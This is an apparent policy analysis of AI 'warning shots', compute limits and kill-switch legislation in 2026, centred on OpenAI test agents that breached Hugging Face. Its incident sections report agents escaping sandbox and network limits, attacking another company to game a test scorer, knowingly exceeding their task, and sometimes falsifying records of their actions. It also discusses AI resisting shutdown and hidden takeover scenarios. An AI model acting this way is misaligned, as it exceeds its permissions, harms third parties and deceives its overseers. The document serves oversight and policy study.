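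*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model of competing developers to argue that a warning shot changes little unless it changes what each developer stands to gain or lose. Under some assumptions about how a developer compares itself with its rival, the warning makes both speed up. The model implies that a disaster would slow developers mainly by frightening governments into making them liable for harm. It doesn't include the possibility that developers' staff refuse to continue.

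### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The MIRI Technical Governance Team tried to make the dispute more precise in a blog post on 4 August 2026, which it also published on LessWrong. The post sets out eight conditions that an event must meet before it leads to effective action:

1. Likely: there is a realistic chance that the event will happen.
2. Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent the worst.
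3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough to feel like a single moment, so that people do not gradually get used to it.
5. Unexpected: it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believed.
6. Attributed to AI: people think that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. Backlash: it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
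8. Response available: somebody has a well-developed policy ready and is in a position to promote it.

The team graded several kinds of event as a pass, uncertain or a fail on the first seven. It did not grade them on the eighth, whether a policy is ready, because that depends little on which event occurs.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but the team sees two main weaknesses in it as a warning shot. First, investigators might never establish that AI was involved. They still don't know where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and a pathogen designed with AI need not show any sign of it. The AI developer's records might help, but the developer could have deleted them or might want to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. Second, the public might want more AI, since doctors would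 probably be using it to fight the disease. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while developers continued their work.

Military uses of AI are less likely to provide a warning shot. Since 2017, the US armed forces have been developing Maven, a system that uses AI to analyse surveillance and suggest targets. About 80,000 personnel now use it. Its development has been gradual and much of its use is secret, so the public has no single event to react to. An army that finds AI useful will probably buy more. The team thinks armed robots confronting a crowd would be much more shocking, especially at home. But Ukraine's ground robots carried out nearly 24,500 missions in the first quarter of 2026 without causing a worldwide outcry. People might also blame the police or the robot's manufacturer, and many would rather lose machines than soldiers. A dramatic advance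 in drone software could alarm defence officials, but they would probably want the software themselves.

Cyberattacks on infrastructure pass more of the tests. They already happen, they can be very disruptive, and investigators can sometimes show that AI took part. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. By contrast, a more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours but left little lasting impression outside the security world. The team's main doubts are that people now expect cyberattacks and that companies will offer AI as the defence. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would be angry at that state.

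The team concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will produce an appropriate response. These grades are judgements by people who already want a halt, not measurements. One could test the eight conditions by checking whether they distinguish past disasters that changed the law from those that did not.

A larger gap is that the team has not yet graded a rogue-AI event, although it lists an escaped system and a near miss as candidates for later work. The pessimistic conclusion therefore rests on events in which people misuse AI or armies adopt it. People would almost certainly attribute a rogue-AI event to AI, and companies would find it harder to present more AI as the remedy, though some would try.

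The number of events also matters. If, for illustration, an event had an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions independently, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. With five such events, the chance that at least one met all eight would be about 60%. But each failed warning may make people less willing to listen to the next (the Lemoine effect), which would lower that chance.

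### Whether governments need a disaster at all

Some people who want governments to act think both sides rely too much on warnings. *Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians could wait for Chernobyl or 9/11 before acting because their own lives were mostly not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once politicians understand that, the essay argues, they will treat AI as seriously as a possible war. It compares this to nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

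The comparison is less encouraging than the essay suggests. Governments that recognised the potential of nuclear weapons before the first test responded by trying to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament but could not agree on the details, and an arms race followed. A reader raised a different objection, arguing that most people's beliefs are emotional and that abstract predictions rarely change them. The reader thought vivid fictional scenarios might persuade people in place of a real disaster.

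Evidence on how much a disaster would change sceptics' minds is limited. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, cites a forecasting study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

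The second figure makes the sceptics look extraordinarily stubborn. The post's author considers whether they were expecting a strong public reaction, but is not convinced, because even a ten-year global pause would eventually end. If the sceptics did expect such a reaction to make the world safer, their forecast might barely change even if they strongly supported new laws. A survey of which policies they would support after each event would be more useful for planning an off switch.

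### What governments lose while they wait

In June 2026 Peter Barnett, one of the researchers behind MIRI's off-switch agenda, examined how delay would affect that option. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) identifies fifteen developments that would make a regime like MIRI's draft treaty much harder or impossible to impose, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Reversibility | Developments |
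|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can run and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new chips; developers learn to train across scattered clusters; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI or strongly supports it; geopolitics changes, for instance through war |
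| Reversible | Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states will not enforce the rules |

The five developments hardest to reverse all concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. A warning shot would not make researchers forget an efficient training method. Most of the reversible developments are political, and a warning shot could plausibly undo them, since a frightened government might accept inspectors it had refused the year before. Waiting therefore does less harm if politics is the main obstacle than if the technology is changing quickly.

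Many of the developments also make others worse. On Barnett's chart, eight of them can directly lead to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. He applies that term to any model that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that would, or be modified to do either.

### Why a trained model is harder to control

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can then run it on a cluster of only a few. Once the model is trained, governments may have to watch every small cluster in the world rather than a small number of very large sites.

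Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. At 80 gigabytes each, sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so someone could load such a model on them with little memory to spare, and no inspector would have a reason to visit.

Deleting the model would not solve this. Developers train with many copies of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints. A government could order the developer to erase them all and still be unable to prove to a rival that nobody had kept a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The rival would have to assume that the model still existed, and might want one of its own.

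Waiting for a clear warning may mean waiting until somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous system, when the easiest time to control it has passed. A warning from a weaker model comes earlier, but people tend to dismiss such warnings.

Governments also cannot plan to wait until just before the last safe moment. Barnett says that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could reply that this argument would have justified acting at any time in the past decade, and could go on justifying it indefinitely. That reply works well against a halt, which is expensive, but has less force against cheap preparations.

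### How quickly better methods weaken a limit

Algorithmic progress is the easiest of the fifteen developments to quantify. MIRI's treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now will take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in about 67 days.

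Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how long sixteen H100s would take to reach the same result at different rates, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 years | 15 months | 7 months |
| 3× | 20 months | 7 months | 67 days |
| 10× | 6 months | 18 days | 43 hours |
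| 60× | 30 days | 12 hours | 12 minutes |

The last figure is not a realistic forecast, because it assumes methods will improve 216,000-fold in three years. But even the first column is worrying, because at sixtyfold improvement a year, waiting one year cuts a five-year job to a month.

Regulators could lower the limit to keep up, until it reached the treaty's other threshold, 10²² FLOP, below which nobody needs permission to train. A training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after about four years if the compute required fell threefold a year, after two years at tenfold, and after just over thirteen months at sixtyfold. After that, regulators would have to police runs that the treaty was meant to exempt.

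Estimates of the rate still vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold in a deliberately conservative calculation and cites an estimate of sixfold for modern models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That figure comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after allowing for cheaper hardware. It is therefore a better measure of how easily someone could use a dangerous model than of how easily they could train one.

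The highest figure comes from MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute to date, and measures how quickly that amount fell. The sixtyfold figure is an average across ability levels, weighted by personal judgement, and the median is sixteenfold. For the following year, the post forecast a fall of about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader accepted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score might be falling 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the progress in algorithms.

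Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author admits that the answer might change from day to day. Researchers often do not know how much computing power a company used, and companies can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. On present evidence, a government cannot tell whether a treaty limit would stay useful for one year or five.

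### Would small clusters benefit as much?

One finding suggests that limits might last longer than these rates imply. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested older and newer methods and found that most of the gains came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. According to Epoch AI, the paper's modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, about 100,000 times beyond its largest experiment, the paper estimated that efficiency grew 2.23-fold a year. At that rate, sixteen H100s would still need more than five months after three years, instead of 67 days.

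If this is right, some of the measured progress happened because companies kept building bigger clusters, and that progress would slow under a halt. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. If a treaty limited their computing for years, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The limit would then encourage research that weakens it, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well.

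Those restrictions would have to cover more than algorithms. Epoch AI's review attributes much of the progress to better training data, including data that larger models generate for smaller ones. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one, keeping 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Imitation spreads existing abilities but does not by itself create new ones. Imitators would therefore have nothing dangerous to copy if a halt began before anyone had trained a dangerous model, but they might if it began later.

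### A pause also gets harder to keep

Growth in computing can weaken an agreement after governments have signed it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop developing AI but keep adding chips, and their total computing doubles every six months. If the trailing country secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it restarts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months because it has many more chips. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

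As the time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. If both countries verifiably keep up their safety research, the pause lasts 25.5 months. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years.

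Gan took several of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and describes them as illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more useful than the exact months. In the model, a country that was still six months behind but had as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If rivals become more equal while governments wait for a warning, the agreement they eventually want will need more monitoring. The catch-up time shrinks in the model because computing keeps growing, so not making new AI chips during the pause would remove the cause.

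### Cheap steps for undecided governments

Barnett recommends five things that governments could do without deciding whether a halt will ever be necessary:

1. Find out where existing AI chips are, and require new ones to prove their location in order to work. Governments should also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large cloud companies instead.
2. Keep chip-making concentrated in a few places by controlling exports of the equipment.
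3. Pay for research on ways to tell training from inference that could withstand a hostile state.
4. Make developers report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could work permanently at AI companies, as they do at nuclear plants.
5. Begin sharing information between the United States and China, for example on the location of large data centres.

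He describes the drawbacks as relatively small. They probably would be for most people, but might not be for a university that wanted its own cluster. Moving small buyers to the cloud would also strengthen the largest technology companies, and Barnett lists the growing influence of AI companies among the developments that could prevent a halt. He considers that influence reversible, whereas widely scattered chips are difficult to gather again, so the move may still be worthwhile.

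The fourth recommendation comes closest to replacing the warning shot, because officials with regular reports would not have to wait for something to go wrong in public. But Barnett acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers cannot yet translate a score into a level of risk. An inspector might therefore report that a model had improved a great deal without being able to tell officials whether it was time to stop.

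## July to December 2026: a rogue-agent incident and the kill-switch bills

In June 2026 Barnett advised governments to prepare without waiting for a warning. The following month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, two members of Congress introduced a bill on AI kill switches. The months since then are the first real test of whether governments act on such a warning, and what they do.

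### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses on public models to find the most its models could do. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. Some got around both restrictions, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

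OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

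Wijk and colleagues found that the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many agents had received tasks that nobody could solve, because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had found a way to generate the right answers by cheating, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the operation did not improve their scores.

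OpenAI (2026) had explained more simply on 21 July that the models were after the test solutions. The correction gives little support to the idea that the agents were seeking power for its own sake, although some of them noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably outside their task, and carried on. One reader of a later essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description of systems that were trying very hard to finish a job. The distinction makes little difference to an official with an off switch, but it matters more to the argument that AI could lead to human extinction, because that argument needs systems that keep pursuing the wrong goal when the stakes are much higher than a test score.

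The investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI, which set the dates the three researchers could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They gave much of the work of reading about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, mostly in small tests aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the investigation didn't cover the company's safeguards or planned repairs.

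### Eight weeks of smaller warnings

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | |
| Late June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system | Representative Nathaniel Moran introduces an AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing | |
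| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Agents turn back to OpenAI's own network | Date stamp on the draft AI Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices, begins stopping the tests, and connects its agents to Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | |
| 23 July | | Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |

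An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access and message-board activity in late May. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant the message board was. They cleared it by accident during repairs, and the agents soon built another. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face found out about the hack before OpenAI did, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it while it was happening.

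Fifty-four days passed between the first unauthorised access and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Throughout that time, OpenAI had every log and could have shut the tests down. It began shutting the runs down the same day it understood what was happening, and later deactivated and encrypted the prototype responsible for most of the activity. This is the recognition problem from the earlier option-value example, on the scale of one company. A better kill switch would not have helped before 19 July, but an inspector with access to the logs and authority to ask questions might have.

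According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the breach, but not which model. Until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a government seeking a shutdown would not have known which company to send the order to.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

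Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI did. That timing supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a shock helps those who already have a plan, and it helps explain why the bill fits the incident rather badly.

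The draft would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the amount used to train GPT-4 and about 70 times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. A dollar threshold also becomes looser over time, because as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, developers can build a more capable system for the same $100 million.

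In an analysis for TechTarget, a lawyer concluded that the revenue condition would probably limit the bill to major developers and systems builders. This would spare small firms, but also a laboratory that spent billions on training and sold nothing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise both definitions every year, taking into account the cost to small businesses and the risks to national security, and could close such gaps.

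Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to an older version. Barnett and Scher had proposed something similar, an off switch with several levels.

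Four kinds of "covered incident" could trigger a government order:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

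Only the second requires anyone to have been harmed. The list is in effect a set of red lines agreed in advance. If Congress passed it, officials could act before anyone died.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred and could order a proportionate response. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn affected users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Keeping the weights makes an order reversible but leaves a dangerous model in storage, where somebody could steal it.

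A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft sets no expiration date for orders.

Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion, even the higher fine is less than a day's revenue, so the power to take the company to court may be the more serious threat. The draft also exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exemption might cover a kill switch that fails when it is needed.

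### Would it have applied in July?

The draft might not cover the OpenAI incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is sensible, since developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose and should not have to report every success as an emergency. But OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered everything they did. Officials could reply that a test stops being one when it reaches another company's servers. The draft does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Congress could fix this by adding one line that limits the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the developer's own systems.

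The exclusion also affects the requirement to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after it went public. If they ran from the unauthorised access in late May, the report would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the attack. A report that early might have made a great difference, but OpenAI could have invoked the draft's exclusion by saying that the agents were only in training or testing.

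The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also cites the export controls that the Commerce Department put on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

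In practice, the government had already used an export law to take two frontier models away from their users, though no disaster had occurred. Lieu's office calls this use of the law awkward and says the new bill addresses the problem. However, the draft's four covered incidents do not include a weakness that researchers find in a model's safeguards, and the Secretary could act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred". Homeland Security therefore probably could not have ordered that suspension under the draft. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the law covers, but the draft lets the department revise only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology.

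The power has two more limits. An order would go only to the company whose system was involved, so if one developer's model proved dangerous, its rivals could keep running similar ones. The draft also has no specific provision for stopping training. Lieu acknowledged this on CNBC on 6 August, saying, "We don't slow down how they build their models." He added that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The interview is reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

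### Other proposals, and a refusal

In November, Feldgoise and colleagues counted two more bills in Congress as kill-switch proposals: S. 5417 in the Senate and one by Representative Tom Kean in the House. A rule aimed at developers may not be enough, they write, because a cloud company, chip owner or network operator may control the relevant switch, and stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may take several of them working together. The Lieu bill puts its duties on companies that operate AI systems and offer them to others.

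On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety after what Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes as alarm over rogue AI incidents. The order revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, but it only asks experts to consider one and does not yet require it (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later Newsom named four advisers, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), they would also look at placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. After OpenAI's experience in May and June, that looks like the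 more useful half of the order. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor may have to decide what to do with the advice.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three broader federal proposals that had appeared by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan had introduced an earlier version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and saw the Hugging Face attack as possibly the first of a series, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators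 inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

A rule about releases would not have caught the July incident, because the agents ran mostly on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. According to The Next Web, Europe's reporting rules may not cover unreleased models either. Evaluators inside the company could have caught the incident, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, many of them would not apply until mid-2028.

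| Measure | What government could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | One company's model, after an incident | Bill in the House |
| Newsom's executive order | Nothing yet | Advisers at work |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, until approval | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model; growth in capabilities beyond a limit | Discussion draft |

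Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The objection in the headline is that superintelligences built in the United States would overrun Britain anyway. This is a good argument against a British halt, since most of the world's advanced clusters are in the United States. It is weaker against a switch for models running in British data centres, because those models could do harm in Britain whatever the Americans did. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead proposed an international compact on keeping humans in control.

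### Grading the incident

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, does not grade rogue-AI events. Its list for later work includes a near miss in which a system is caught while copying out its own weights. The July agents did not go that far, at least in what OpenAI and the investigators have described. The grades below apply the team's eight conditions to the incident, and others could reasonably grade it differently.

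| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Pass | OpenAI could still stop the agents |
| Visceral | Uncertain | A vivid story, but with no known deaths and little that the public could see |
| Sudden | Pass | The attack and both disclosures took less than two weeks |
| Unexpected | Pass | The scale surprised even an investigator |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI named its own models |
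| Backlash | Uncertain | Demands for controls, but few for less AI |
| Response available | Pass for a kill switch; fail for consolidation | A bill was ready for one and not for the other |

The grade for surprise is based largely on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, but found that hundreds had cooperated, some of them risking failure on their own tasks to get information for the group. Ordinary voters may have seen the attack as just another computer break-in. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products, whereas the Colonial Pipeline attack made people queue for petrol.

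Backlash is the hardest to grade. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, with majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. That support is overwhelming, but respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, and people can want a shutdown capability without wanting AI shut down. The bill's sponsors also chose to publish this figure. A poll on whether people would accept losing their chatbot for a year would better measure support for a halt.

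Some of the bill's supporters wanted faster development. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, wrote in the press release that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate, an argument that critics of an off switch fear. Moran said that AI should keep advancing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, and OpenAI offered Hugging Face special access to its models for security work. The MIRI team, writing in August, also expected cyberattacks to lead mainly to more use of AI for defence.

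As for the last condition, MIRI's draft treaty had been public since November 2025, so a detailed plan for consolidation existed, but it had no sponsor with a bill in Congress.

### Did the warning work?

There is a good case that it did. Members of both parties put their names to a shutdown bill even though nobody had died, and by December members of Congress were proposing approval before release, evaluators inside companies and limits on the growth of capabilities, which go well beyond a kill switch. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs while it tightened security. Anthropic and Meta models also hacked other companies during testing, which kept the subject in the news and made it hard to treat OpenAI's incident as a fluke. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, called the Lieu bill "a great step in the right direction" but said more work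 was needed on the risk of extinction.

The case against is that almost five months later none of the federal bills was law, and the one closest to the incident would not build what the fallback needs. That bill applies to models, and its only measure specifically for computing resources is a possible requirement that companies be able to reduce the computing they allocate to a model. It would not require anyone to register or move chips, or to declare a data centre. The December proposals, as Transformer describes them, also apply to models and the companies that make them. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so even if all of these proposals became law, the government would still have no list of the AI chips in its own country.

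The Lieu bill also does not provide for other countries to take part. It would allow investigations abroad where the law permits, and its definition of a covered company does not exclude foreign ones, but an order from Homeland Security would have little effect on a developer whose staff and servers were in China.

Both readings are partly right, and they differ because of the kind of incident this was. The agents ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI could stop them as soon as it knew. A legislator who wants to prevent a repeat will sensibly think of kill switches, reporting and better monitoring, since nothing that happened in July depended on chips whose location was unknown. An incident would make the case for consolidation if a model's weights ended up on computers that nobody could find, but by then gathering the chips would be far harder.

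Cotra doubts that governments can count on a clearer warning. In her view, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside such a company by about the end of February 2027. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and later ones might make more. "Halfway" is a personal impression, and, as some of her readers pointed out, a hidden operation is a long way from control of a country. Her point about concealment doesn't depend on either, and it has some support, since OpenAI overlooked agents that were barely hiding for eight weeks.

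If that is right, the practical course is to add parts of the fallback to bills that already have supporters. The Lieu draft would let CISA inspect a site to confirm that a company had obeyed an order. An amendment could require covered companies to tell the agency beforehand where their models run and on how many chips, including rented ones. This requirement would reach only a handful of companies and miss most of the world's chips, but it would give the United States the beginnings of a domestic chip register.

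## Autumn 2026: could officials stop an AI system in practice?

OpenAI stopped its own agents in July 2026, on hardware it controlled, soon after it understood what they were doing. Officials would have to step in only if a company could not or would not act. People often assume that someone could then shut the system down, and in October a team led by Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, examined whether American law allows it.

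Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid law makes no provision for an industrial site that has to lose power at once, or for a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. Their conclusion covers only American authority over sites that run frontier models for users, which are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than training sites.

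### Why cutting the power comes last

The white paper arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and cancel passwords and other credentials | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
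| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data centre operator | Officials miss one route, or their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

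Officials would need the sixth rung if the developer refused to act, could no longer act, or had been compromised. They would also need it if people could not agree quickly enough that the system was out of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown, so a capable system might anticipate an attempt to stop it and cause several of these failures at once.

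Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

### When a power cut would help

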